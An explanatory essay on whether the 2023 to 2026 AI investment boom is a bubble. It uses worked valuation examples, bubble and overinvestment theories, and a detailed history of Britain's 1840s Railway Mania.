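# Is the AI investment boom a bubble? Share prices, earlier technology booms and the falling labour share

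## What is a bubble, and how does it differ from a high price?

From 2023 to late 2026, spending on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) and the share prices of companies connected with AI rose together. Many people compared the rise with the railway booms of the nineteenth century and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when internet companies' shares soared and then collapsed. In October 2026, AI share prices began to fall sharply. Whether the rise was a bubble depends on how share prices during it compared with what the companies were worth, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "bubble".

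*Asset price inflation* is a sustained rise in the prices of shares, property or other assets. Consumer price inflation is a rise in the prices of what households consume, such as food, fuel and haircuts. The two can diverge for years, because the basket of goods and services used to measure the cost of living contains no shares. Higher bread prices leave everyone who buys bread worse off, whereas higher share prices make current owners richer on paper but give people still saving to buy shares less future income for each dollar they invest.

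### What a share is worth

The *fundamental value* of an asset is what it is worth from the cash its owner can expect to receive, discounted to today. Discounting means marking future money down for the wait and the risk. If investors could earn 8% a year on something equally risky, then 108 next year is worth 100 now, and 8% is their *required return*. Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, the lecture Robert Shiller gave on receiving the Nobel prize in economics, writes the value of a share as the sum of all its expected future dividends (the cash a company pays to its shareholders), each divided by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting, where r is the required return. If next year's dividend is D and dividends then grow at a constant rate g, lower than r, each term equals the previous one times (1 + g)/(1 + r). The endless series adds up to something very short:

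P = D / (r − g)

A share is expected to pay a dividend of 5 next year, and investors require a return of 8%. If they expect dividends to grow 3% a year, the share is worth 5 / (0.08 − 0.03) = 100. If they expect 5.5%, it is worth 5 / (0.08 − 0.055) = 200. Raising expected growth by 2.5 percentage points doubles the price, and there is no bubble at either price. The price would also be 200 if expected growth stayed at 3% and the required return fell to 5.5%.

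Most of that value lies a long way off. At 3% growth, the first ten dividends account for about 38% of the price of 100. At 5.5% they account for only 21% of the price of 200, so nearly four-fifths of what the buyer pays for is cash that arrives more than a decade later. This is why a good or bad year of profits rarely settles an argument about a fast-growing company. (Strictly, growth of 5.5% for ever is too much if the economy grows at 4% or 5%, because the company would end up larger than the economy. Real valuations let growth fade.)

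Counting only dividends is a simplification, because companies also return cash to their owners by buying back shares. In their survey chapter *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets*, Hirano and Toda (2024) consider a company that pays no dividends and spends all its cash on buybacks. If only dividends count, its shares are a pure bubble, because they pay nothing but have a positive price. Yet the company as a whole is worth exactly the cash it generates. It therefore makes sense to compare a company's total market value with all the cash it can return to its owners.

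For a quicker measure than a forecast, investors use the *price-earnings ratio*, the price of a share divided by the company's yearly profit per share. If the company in the example earns 10 a share and pays out half, its ratio is 10 at the lower price and 20 at the higher one. *Capital expenditure* is a company's spending on long-lived equipment and buildings, which in the AI boom are mostly chips and data centres. It leaves less cash for owners now in the hope of more later. The *labour share* is the fraction of national or business income paid to workers. Much of the rest goes to the owners of companies, so an investor who expects AI to lower the labour share has a reason to pay more for shares whether or not there is a bubble.

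### The part of the price that rests on resale

A bubble is a period in which an asset's price exceeds its fundamental value:

P = F + B

F is the fundamental value and B is the bubble. The split follows from simple accounting, which Hirano and Toda set out formally. Someone who buys a share and later sells it receives the dividends in between and then the resale price, and today's price is the discounted value of both. If the discounted resale price shrinks to zero as the sale date moves further into the future, the dividends explain the whole price. If some of it remains however distant the sale is, that remainder is B, and buyers pay it only because they expect to pass it on to the next buyer.

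Economic theorists usually define a bubble this way. The Chicago Fed, part of the US central bank, contrasts this definition with the everyday use of the word for a boom that ends in a bust. The Chicago economist Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Shiller, has a stricter version of the everyday sense: an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of the definitions, collects statements that there is only one definition, or that most economists agree on one, although many different definitions are in use.

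The choice of definition affects how a crash is interpreted. In the worked example, the price halves if investors lower their growth forecast from 5.5% to 3%. Anyone using the everyday sense would call that a bubble bursting, but under the definition P = F + B, investors revised their estimate of F and B was zero throughout.

### Rational and behavioural bubbles

Why would anyone pay for B? One answer involves no foolishness at all. Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described this kind of *rational bubble* in 1982. Investors will hold the bubble part of a price only if they expect it to earn the required return, as they do with any other asset. It pays no dividends, so the whole return has to come from growth. Suppose the required return is 8% and there is a 10% chance each year that the bubble collapses to zero. Then nine times out of ten the bubble survives, and its growth in those years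 has to make up for the tenth:

0.9 × (1 + growth) + 0.1 × 0 = 1.08, so growth = 20%

A surviving bubble must therefore grow 20% a year. If the yearly chance of collapse were 20%, it would have to grow 35%. Here is what happens to the share worth 100 if its price starts with a bubble of 20 on top:

| Year | Fundamental value | Bubble | Price | Chance that the bubble has lasted this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
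| 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 100% |
| 5 | 116 | 50 | 166 | 59% |
| 10 | 134 | 124 | 258 | 35% |

By year ten the bubble makes up nearly half the price, and the owner would lose that much if it collapsed. Yet every buyer along the way made a fair bet. The price also rises at an accelerating rate, which is the pattern that statistical tests for explosive prices are designed to detect.

The bubble depends on investors not knowing when it will end. If everyone knew it would end in year ten, nobody would pay the inflated price in year nine, so nobody would pay it in year eight, and so on back to the start. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from Australia's central bank, explains that investors can be sure the bubble will eventually collapse and still hold the asset, because they do not know when.

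There is a second constraint, and it is harder to get around. Somebody has to be able to afford the thing. Take a bubble worth a fifth of a country's yearly output, in an economy that grows 5% a year. Growing at 20%, it would exceed the country's whole yearly output within thirteen years. Buyers who can see that coming will refuse to buy earlier, and the same backward reasoning applies. Tirole (1985), in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, worked out the conditions for a bubble in an economy where each young generation saves by buying assets from the old. Roughly, a lasting bubble needs an economy whose growth keeps up with the return that investors demand. (Jean Tirole also claimed that in certain economies a bubble *must* appear. Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, give a counterexample to that claim as Tirole stated it.)

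The conditions for a bubble are even stricter for shares. In 1997 Manuel Santos and Michael Woodford proved that rational bubbles cannot arise if dividends make up a non-negligible part of the economy's total resources. Hirano and Toda add that, in an economy without economy-wide risk, a rational bubble on a dividend-paying asset requires the ratio of price to dividends to grow without limit, so a share with a very high but stable ratio is highly priced but not in a rational bubble.

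Until recently this left theorists with little to say about technology shares. Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2025), in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, built a model in which a bubble on such shares is the only possible outcome. The model concerns a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, like steam or computing. While the technology is young, it raises the productivity of knowledge-intensive work faster than that of other work, and share prices grow faster than dividends. Once it matures and the gains even out, the bubble collapses. Everyone in the model knows this will happen, but not when. The model shows that such a bubble can exist under certain assumptions, including that investors dislike risk less than many finance models assume. There is little evidence for rational bubbles in actual markets, and Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles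 for Fama*, remark that recent findings have "not been kind to these theories".

The *behavioural* account starts from how people form beliefs about value. Shiller describes a bubble as a kind of social epidemic. News of rising prices excites investors, and the excitement spreads from person to person, amplifying stories that might justify the rise. Those stories draw in more buyers, some of them doubtful about the asset but envious of others' gains. Shiller does not think investors have to be crazy for this to happen. They get carried from one superficially plausible theory of value to the next, and the news media help.

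*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI shares, lists the standard reasons why level-headed traders may not sell enough of an overpriced share to bring its price back down. Pessimists often cannot easily bet against a share, so optimists set the price. Betting against a bubble is also risky, because it can grow for a long time before it bursts, and some sophisticated traders would rather profit from its growth. In practice the two accounts overlap, because a trader in a behavioural bubble can act rationally by buying a share they think is overpriced and planning to sell it to an enthusiast.

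### Why a bubble is hard to prove while it lasts

Suppose the share from the example trades at 200. One analyst expects 3% growth, thinks 8% is a fair return for the risk, and concludes that half the price is a bubble. Another expects 5.5% growth and finds no bubble. A third agrees with the first about growth but thinks investors now accept a return of 5.5% a year, and also finds no bubble. They all see the same price and dividend, but they disagree about growth over the coming decades or about other people's attitude to risk. The first is a forecast and the second a guess, and neither appears in the market data.

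Fama's objection is that anyone who says a price is wrong needs a model of the right price, and in particular of how much extra return investors demand for bearing risk. Every test of mispricing therefore tests two hypotheses together: that the market prices assets correctly and that the model is right. If the data conflict with the combination, either the market or the model may be wrong. *My Life in Finance* dates Fama's main statement of this "joint hypothesis problem" to 1970. More recently, Fama told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that the two hypotheses are "joined at the hip", and that testing a model of risk and return takes about a lifetime of data.

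Shiller's best-known finding illustrates the problem. In 1981 he reported that US share prices had moved far more than they should have if they were rational forecasts of dividends discounted at a constant rate. He took this to suggest that most of the movement had little to do with information about future dividends. Fama accepts that prices swing widely, but attributes the extra movement to changes over time in the return investors require. The data are inconsistent with rational forecasting and a constant discount rate together, but they can't show which assumption is wrong.

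Fama's side cannot prove that prices are right without a model either, though, and Shiller points out that the usual tests are weak. Month by month, a market that drifts slowly away from value and back looks almost exactly like one in which price changes are unpredictable. Nor does the joint problem make every price defensible. At a required return of 8%, our share would need dividend growth of 7% a year for ever to be worth 500, and no company can outgrow the economy indefinitely. So we can sometimes say that the beliefs a price requires are absurd, but most arguments about AI shares concern beliefs between cautious and absurd, which are much harder to judge.

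In 2013 Fama challenged other economists to try to predict a bubble, as Guo (2026) recalled in a radio report, *Are we in an AI bubble?* Greenwood and colleagues took up the challenge. They found 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had risen by more than 100% in two years and had beaten the market by more than 100 percentage points. Over the next two years, 21 of the 40 crashed by 40% or more, but the average return was about the same as the market's. A steep rise was thus a warning of a possible crash but a poor guide to whether selling would pay.

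A crash does not prove that there was a bubble. In a model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, prices shoot up and then collapse as investors gradually learn how profitable a new technology will be, yet the price always equals the fundamental value, given the information available at the time.

### A technology can succeed while its investors lose

An investor's return depends on the price paid as well as on what the company goes on to do. People often defend high share prices by pointing out that the technology is real. That is relevant to the company's prospects, since a useless technology will not produce much cash, but it doesn't show that the price is reasonable.

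The buyer in the earlier example pays 200 for a share because everyone expects 5.5% growth. A year later it becomes clear that growth will be 3%. The next dividend will be 5.15, so the share is now worth 5.15 / 0.05 = 103. Including the dividend of 5 already received, the buyer has 108, a loss of 46%. The company is still profitable and growing, and the price of 200 need not have been a bubble, because an honest mistake about growth is enough to explain the loss.

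The gap can be wider, because the benefits of a technology do not all go to the companies that sell it. If competitors can offer the same product, prices fall and customers keep most of the gain. Wang and Chen use the internet as their example. Search, online shopping and cloud computing became central to the economy, but the market had priced many internet companies of the late 1990s far above the cash they ever produced.

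Investors' losses do not undo the technology, either. In Hirano and colleagues' model, the bubble raises money for new companies, which hire more researchers, and the knowledge they produce stays useful after share prices collapse. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, made a similar point in October 2025, saying that industrial bubbles could even be good because society keeps the inventions afterwards. That may well be right about society, but the shareholders who paid for the inventions can still end up with very little.

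## Why do new technologies lead to overinvestment?

A company overinvests when it builds something that costs more than the benefit the company can reasonably expect. Share prices above fundamental value encourage this. Suppose a company can sell new shares for 200 each when they are worth only 100, and spends the money on data centres. Even if every 100 it spends creates only 70 of value, each new share brings in 140 of value, so the existing owners gain and the buyers of the new shares lose. Several of the explanations below are therefore about why share prices rise too high. The others concern the spending itself and would apply even if every share were correctly priced.

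Idle capacity after a crash is not proof that investors made a mistake, because a sensible investment can lose money. The theories differ a good deal on whether overinvestment results from mistakes.

### Learning whether the technology works

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explain the rise and fall of technology shares without assuming that investors are irrational. In their model, an economy has an established technology and a new one, and nobody knows how much the new one would raise or lower productivity. A few small companies try the new technology, and everyone observes the results. If they are good enough, the whole economy switches to it, which is costly and irreversible.

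While the technology is a small part of the economy, uncertainty about it raises share prices. The share from the previous section pays a dividend of 5 next year and is worth 100 if dividends grow 3% a year and investors require an 8% return. If growth is instead equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the share is worth 71 in the bad case and 167 in the good one, or 119 on average. Expected growth is still 3%, but the good outcome adds more to the price than the bad one takes away. Investors do not require a higher return for this risk, because the new companies make up only a small part of anyone's wealth.

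Then good news makes growth of 5% look certain, and the share price goes to 167. But the same news makes it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. A disappointment would then hurt every company at once, and investors cannot avoid that risk by diversifying, so they require a higher return. If that return rises from 8% to 10%, the share price falls 40%, from 167 to 100, even though the technology succeeded and nobody lowered their forecast of its growth.

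Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 such histories. The economy adopted the new technology in only about 2% of them. In those histories, the ratio of the new companies' market value to the capital invested in them typically rose steeply and then fell for about five years. In the rest, the ratio drifted gently down. Investors earned a fair return on average across all the histories and never expected a fall. Historians see a boom and a bust because they study the technologies that were adopted.

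If the model is right, the new companies' shares should become much more sensitive to movements in the rest of the market as their prices fall. This sensitivity, known as *beta*, should peak when prices reach bottom. The beta of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index doubled between 1997 and mid-2002, a few months before the index reached its low. The beta of American railway shares rose from about 0.2 to about 1.8 between 1850 and 1856, although the railway figures rest on few shares and have wide margins of error. A crash with no such increase would count against the model. So would a crash in a technology that the wider economy never adopted. Biotechnology, one of the booms that Pástor and Veronesi mention as motivation, looks rather like such a case, since most biotechnology shares lost three-quarters of their value in the later 1980s, when the technology had barely affected most industries.

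A larger difficulty is that Pástor and Veronesi's model contains no overinvestment, because its new companies use a negligible amount of capital. They acknowledge this, and add that the 1990s clearly saw too much spending on internet infrastructure and that irrationality may have contributed. They also tried a version in which companies keep the gains from the technology only for a while, after which all the gains go to workers. This version still produced a boom and bust, but a milder one. Anyone who expects AI to replace workers would want to change the assumption that workers eventually receive the gains.

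### Optimists, and the people who sell to them

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that when investors disagree and the pessimists cannot act on their views, share prices reflect the views of the optimists. To bet against a share, an investor has to sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Many pessimists don't do this because it requires a willing lender, a fee and some collateral, and the possible loss has no upper limit.

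Suppose five investors value a share at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, and there are enough shares for two of them. The price will be 120, because the second most optimistic investor will pay no more than that. If their valuations spread out to 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180, the price rises to 140, although the average valuation is still 100. Valuations spread out like this when a technology is new. Companies then sell their overpriced shares to pay for building, so the optimists' valuations also determine how much gets built.

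José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong took this further in 2003. In their model, traders put too much faith in their own information, and a trader who is pessimistic about a share today may be optimistic next month. The share's owner may therefore be able to sell it later to someone more optimistic. Buyers will pay for that chance, so they may pay more for the share than they think its future dividends are worth. High prices should come with heavy trading, because buyers hold the share partly to resell it.

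Miller's argument awkwardly assumes that buyers don't lower their own estimates, even though they should if they know that pessimists are missing from the market. The theory also implies that overpricing should be worst where short selling is hardest, and that prices should fall when short selling becomes easier. Shares in the largest technology companies are easy to borrow, so the theory would be a poor explanation if they turned out to be the most overpriced. Wang and Chen found the most bubble-like features among private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. That fits the theory, since hardly anyone can short a private company. It also fits other theories, because the profits of these businesses are the hardest to forecast.

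Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, also in 2003, offered one explanation for why professionals who spot an overpriced share don't sell it. Suppose the price will break only when a third of the informed traders sell, and that they notice the overpricing one after another over, say, nine months. A trader who notices today cannot tell whether they are among the first or the last, and one who sells early would miss months of gains. So each of them waits, even though they know that the price is too high and that others know it too. The share can therefore stay overpriced long after enough traders have noticed to bring the price down.

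In this account, any event that everyone sees at the same moment can set off a crash by coordinating the selling, even if it isn't important news. The account also implies that skilled investors hold overpriced shares on the way up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they always push prices back to what the shares are worth. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel later reported that hedge funds did hold technology shares heavily in the dot-com boom. Evidence that the funds had mostly stayed out, or had bet against the boom from the start, would have counted against the theory. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that over-excited buyers have already pushed the price too high, so their theory explains why the overpricing lasts but not how it began.

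### A race for a few dominant positions

Companies can overbuild even when their shares are fairly priced, if they are competing to be among the few that take most of a market's revenue. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, models the AI build-out as this kind of contest in *The AI investment race* (2026).

A textbook contest, simpler than his, shows the logic. Five companies compete for a market worth 1,000, and each one's expected share of it equals its share of the group's spending. Each does best by spending 160 if the others do the same. Together they spend 800, and each expects to receive 200, a profit of 40. If all five spent half as much, each would still expect to receive 200, and its profit would rise to 120. But an agreement to do this would not hold, because once the other four are spending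 80, the fifth does best by spending about 246, for an expected profit of about 189.

None of the companies in the example is over-optimistic. Each counts the revenue it takes from the others as a gain, though for the group it is only a transfer. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe a related problem, the *business-stealing effect*, in which an innovator ignores the profits its product destroys at other companies. A commentary in the Stanford Economic Review (2026) applies this idea to AI developers, whose models replace one another before customers have made full use of them.

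The example also shows how thin the margin for error becomes. The five have spent 800, so if the market turns out to be worth 500, they lose 300 between them. Rungcharoenkitkul's model adds the features that make this worse:

- Companies gain a head start by committing money early, before they know how much customers will pay. This makes a bust more likely.
- Some of the money is debt, which they owe whatever happens. AI hardware is specialised, so in a bust the natural buyers are in trouble too, and sellers have to accept very low prices. The losses grow with the debt.
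- Some of it comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. If the customer fails, the supplier loses an investment and a source of sales together. One failure can then spread, especially where a few companies dominate the network.

Using companies' accounts and the deals they have disclosed, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society. The estimate rises to about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall, because extra capacity then mostly moves customers from one company to another. A larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and only a strong gain in productivity from AI can sustain the boom. *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the BIS's annual report, draws on the same work. It finds that the sector's total surplus (revenue minus investment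 and debt costs) shrinks as companies commit to more investment, and can turn negative if AI raises productivity by only half as much as hoped. The chapter also notes that shortages of chips and electricity can intensify the race to invest, since companies sign long contracts to secure future supply.

The 1.5 is an estimate from a model fitted to data, and nobody has measured the excess directly. It depends on the assumption that a few companies will take most of the market. If customers can switch easily between AI suppliers and several remain profitable, companies have less to gain from racing, although they may race anyway if they believe the gains will be large. Rungcharoenkitkul accepts that demand for AI services is "clearly vast" and could justify a great deal of building, as PYMNTS reported in *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. If data centres stay full after the building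 slows, at prices that cover their cost, that would be good evidence against the overinvestment argument.

A rival theory holds that it is often worth delaying an investment that cannot be undone, because waiting brings information. Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that, when the outcome is uncertain enough, even competitors in a winner-takes-all race may all hold back. Whether companies rush depends on how much a head start is worth compared with what they would learn by waiting. The leading AI companies have evidently decided that the head start is worth more. They may be right, in which case calling the result overinvestment means only that it is bad for them as a group.

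### Borrowed money

Hyman Minsky, an American economist, and Charles Kindleberger, a historian of financial crises, saw credit as central to investment booms. Duke Deep Tech describes Minsky's sequence as one in which an innovation creates new opportunities for profit, a boom follows and turns into euphoria, early investors take their profits, and the rest panic.

Minsky was most interested in how the quality of borrowing changes during a boom. Suppose a company borrows 80 at 8% to build a data centre and must repay the loan over ten years. Its first bill is 14.4, of which 6.4 is interest and 8 is loan repayment. If the data centre earns 15 a year, the company can pay the whole bill. If it earns 8, the company can pay the interest but needs a new loan to replace the old one. If it earns 5, the company has to borrow even to pay the interest, and it survives only if the building gains value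 or lenders stay generous. Minsky called this third case Ponzi finance, though it need not involve fraud. He claimed that good years move borrowers from the first case towards the third, because risky loans keep being repaid and lenders ask for less protection.

Rising prices speed the process up, because buyers can borrow more against an asset that has gained value and use the loan to buy more. Falling prices reverse it. A company that put in 20 of its own money and borrowed 80 loses all of its own money if the asset's value falls by a fifth. If it then has to sell, the sale pushes down the prices of similar assets that others have borrowed against.

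*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that AI companies finance a rising share of their spending with long-term debt and off-balance-sheet borrowing, which is recorded in a separate legal entity instead of among the company's own debts.

Credit cannot be necessary for a boom, though. The dot-com speculation relied mainly on money from shareholders, although the telecom companies that laid the cables did borrow heavily. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), this reliance on shareholders is why the crash never threatened the wider financial system. Credit seems to explain how long a boom lasts and how much damage the bust does better than it explains why the building started. Minsky's ladder implies that more borrowers will depend on refinancing as a boom goes on, so a boom that collapsed while nearly all of them could still pay out of income would be evidence against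 him. The five stages are much less useful for prediction, because they can usually be identified only once the panic has begun.

### Perez's two phases

Carlota Perez, a scholar of technology and economic history, argues in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* that major technologies spread in two phases, with a crash between them. During *installation*, financiers invest heavily in the technology, companies build networks well ahead of demand, and share prices stop reflecting profits. After the crash comes *deployment*, when businesses reorganise their work around the technology, governments and schools adapt, and most of the gains in productivity and living standards arrive.

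This would explain why booms come so long before the benefits. Electric power appeared around 1880 but did not lift American productivity until the 1920s. A railway or a power grid is also of little use until much of it exists, so somebody has to pay for it before there are enough customers. Cautious investors won't do that, so the money comes from impatient speculators.

Perez's scheme and Pástor and Veronesi's model both put the crash near the point where the technology spreads to the whole economy. Perez attributes it to investors getting carried away, whereas Pástor and Veronesi attribute it to a rise in the required return. Beta kept rising while share prices fell, which favours the second explanation, because over-enthusiasm alone gives no obvious reason for beta to rise.

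The scheme's weakness is that it rests on a handful of revolutions, whose phases Perez dated with hindsight. It does not specify how long a phase lasts, so almost any crash can count as the turning point. A technology that transformed the economy without a financial mania would count against the scheme, as would a mania followed by no deployment. Manias without deployment are easy to find among smaller technologies, though Perez would reply that those were not revolutions. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can apply the scheme to AI until they know how important AI will be.

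### Do bubbles pay for something useful?

Perez's account suggests a defence of overinvestment. People who build new technology capture only part of the benefit, so investors who calculated carefully would build too little, and a bubble makes up some of the difference. In the model by Hirano and colleagues from the previous section, the bubble does this by paying for research that stays useful after the crash. The dot-com boom is the usual real example. The commentary in the Taipei Times notes that the boom's fibre-optic cables made the broadband economy possible, and that server capacity which seemed excessive in 2001 was essential by 2005. *AI speculative boom* (Johnson and Novelli, 2025) separates booms that leave something useful behind, such as the railway boom, from those that do not.

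Low prices after a bust can make overinvestment seem more beneficial to society than it was. Suppose a network costs 100 to build and its bankrupt owner sells it for 20. The new owner can charge low prices and still make money, but society has used up 100 of labour and materials. The low resale price moves part of that loss from customers to the original investors without reducing it. The network was worth building only if its services, over its whole life, are worth more than what the same workers and materials would otherwise have produced.

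AI has the further problem that its equipment does not last. After the telecom bust of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived networks cheaply. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that AI chips have such short useful lives that leftover chips will not help anybody enter the market after a bust. Buildings and power connections last longer, so the leftovers would be worth something, but much less than the original spending. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a railway-style bust could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals rather than help newcomers enter.

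The end of an investment boom can also harm the wider economy. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, notes that Britain's railway enthusiasts were right about the technology, but the collapse in spending still pushed the country into a nasty recession. According to the BIS, recessions also followed the canal boom of the 1830s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, expects the end of the data-centre boom to hurt society as well as investors.

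Defenders of bubbles can fairly ask how the money would otherwise have been used. Some of it might have gone to share buybacks or another investment fad, so it is no use comparing a wasteful boom with an ideal one that nobody was going to finance. This defence is weaker for physical resources than for money. Engineers, chips and electricity are scarce, and other users are already paying more for power because of demand from data centres.

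The two sides may also be talking about different parts of the same spending. If AI companies are investing 1.5 times the efficient amount, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline, two-thirds of the money would have been worth spending without any race, and the other third is waste. If they are investing three times the efficient amount, one-third would have been worth spending and two-thirds is waste.

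## What happened in the railway booms?

The most famous railway boom was Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s. The economist Tim Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, gives the usual short version, in which investors got excited about railways, share prices rose to absurd levels, some people lost heavily, and the country got its railways. That version is accurate, but it leaves out how the companies raised the money and whether investors could have known better.

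Britain's first modern passenger railway opened in 1830, between Liverpool and Manchester, and a railway mania followed in the middle of the decade. *This time is different*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), describes it as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Lines cost about twice what the engineers had promised, but by 1845 they paid average dividends of 5% or 6%, and a few paid 10%. This made the sceptics of the 1830s look foolish. When good harvests and low interest rates arrived in 1843 and 1844, people were ready to try again on a larger scale.

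### Deposits first, the rest later

A railway company needed the approval of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, explain how promoters raised the capital. They advertised a scheme in the newspapers and invited applications for shares. Successful applicants paid a deposit of 10% and received a certificate, called scrip, which they could sell. The promoters submitted their plans by the end of November, and Parliament considered them the following year. If Parliament approved the line, the company demanded the other 90% in instalments, known as *calls*, as it needed money for building. The original subscribers were legally liable for every call.

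A subscriber to a £50 railway share might pay a £5 deposit and owe the rest later. If people come to think the fully paid share will be worth £60, the scrip (the partly paid share) is worth £15, because its owner still has £45 to pay. A 20% rise in the value of the railway has tripled the subscriber's money. If they think it will be worth £40, the subscriber has lost the deposit and still owes £45 for something worth £40. This is much like buying with borrowed money, though there is no lender. Gareth Campbell argues in *Deriving the railway mania* (2013) that this arrangement amplified the boom, since small deposits could start many schemes at once, and that the later calls for the unpaid money pushed share prices down.

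The delay between promising and paying is visible in the figures that Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, compiled:

| Year | Miles authorised by Parliament | Railway investment (£ million) | Investment as a share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 4.5 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 5.0 |
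| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 9.8 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 12.7 |

In 1847 railways accounted for half of all investment in the country, and private investors put more than twice as much into them as the government spent on its armed forces.

The authorised capital turned out to buy much less railway than planned. By August 1846 companies had permission to raise about £146 million in shares for lines that were unfinished or not yet begun, twice the £71 million already spent on lines in service. From 1846 to 1850 they spent about £145 million. Yet by the end of 1850 they had opened only about 4,000 of the 8,110 miles that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1846. (The two sums are not strictly comparable, because companies also borrowed,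 and some of the spending went into lines that opened later.)

Households had to provide this money. Odlyzko puts the income of the Brontë family, who were lower middle class and kept servants, at about £200 a year. Such a family with £100 of savings could pay the deposits on £1,000 of shares, but over the next few years the companies would call for the other £900, or four and a half years' income. Many subscribers had never meant to pay, and had hoped to sell their scrip at a profit before the calls arrived. That worked until the autumn of 1845, when the potato crop failed, the Bank of England raised its interest rate and share prices dropped.

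In the autumn of 1847 a financial panic nearly brought down the banking system, and many people blamed the railways for driving up interest rates. The government ended the panic by telling the Bank of England to break the law and provide cash. Railway spending barely paused, because companies had already sunk so much into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than getting nothing.

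### Prices and dividends

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, built an index of the railways already running before the boom. It stood at 1,000 in January 1843, peaked at 1,717 on 8 August 1845 and ended 1850 at 734. Campbell and Turner's broader index of railway shares peaked on the same day at 1,984 and fell by two-thirds to a low of 673 in April 1850. The fall took nearly five years, with an early drop, a flat year in 1846 and then a long decline. Construction spending peaked two years after share prices.

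Dividends also rose and then fell, but later than share prices. The established lines paid average dividends of 4.4% of shareholders' paid-in capital at the start of 1843, 7.3% in July 1847 and 2.9% at the end of 1850. Judged by current dividends, the boom would have looked healthy for almost two years after share prices began to fall.

Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that were issued at £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by late 1849. She was by then a successful novelist and could bear the loss, but she wrote that others had been "deprived almost of their daily bread".

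The new lines dragged the established ones down with them, because profitable companies had built branches and bought up rivals. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, compares what promoters promised for the new lines with what investors got:

| New lines | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost per mile | about £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000 to £1,500 |
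| Running costs as a share of revenue | 40% | about 50% |
| Yearly profit on capital, worked out from the rows above | 6% | about 1.8% at the midpoints |

An investigation at Brontë's company found that the lines authorised before the boom were earning 7% or more, while those authorised in 1846 were earning less than 0.1%.

The company's chairman had been George Hudson, the "Railway King", whose accounting frauds came to light in 1849, and the public blamed much of the disaster on him. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (McCartney and Arnold, 2003) challenges the usual view that the market was irrational with a theory that the whole episode was a swindle, in which wealthy Londoners used misleading accounts to fleece the provincial middle classes. Odlyzko thinks the main effect of the fraud was to hide the poor returns for a while. Building costs stayed high after the collapse, even though investors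 were far more vigilant and professional accountants were checking the books.

### Odlyzko: the arithmetic was available

Odlyzko argues that by the summer of 1846 investors could have added up published figures and seen that railways would soon have absorbed at least £200 million. They expected dividends of 10%, which required £20 million of profit a year. Even if running costs took only a third of revenue, the railways would need to collect £30 million a year by about 1850, up from £6 million in 1845. The larger plans of the time implied £400 million of capital and £60 million of annual revenue, more than a tenth of national output.

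The 10% figure is partly an inference, since nobody surveyed investors, but an episode from August 1846 offers some evidence. The chairman of the London and North Western Railway told shareholders that, in his personal opinion, the company could not keep up its 10% dividend. The shares fell from about £235 to £223 within days.

Could the railways have earned £30 million? Contemporaries had a way to check. Promoters employed "traffic takers", who counted the travellers on a road and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many. In the 1830s this had worked remarkably well, and by 1845 revenues were within 5% or 10% of the forecasts. Odlyzko applies the same rule to the whole country:

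1. Stage-coaches paid tax according to their capacity, and a well-known book used the tax records to estimate that their passengers travelled 358 million miles in 1834.
2. Doubling that gives 717 million passenger-miles by rail.
3. At two old pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound, passengers would pay just under £6 million a year.
4. Freight brought in a little over half as much as passengers, so it adds about £3 million.

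The total is £9 million, but the traffic takers' forecasts for the individual lines added up to at least £24 million. The most likely reason is that forecasters for competing lines counted the same travellers, so each forecast could look sensible even though the sum was impossible.

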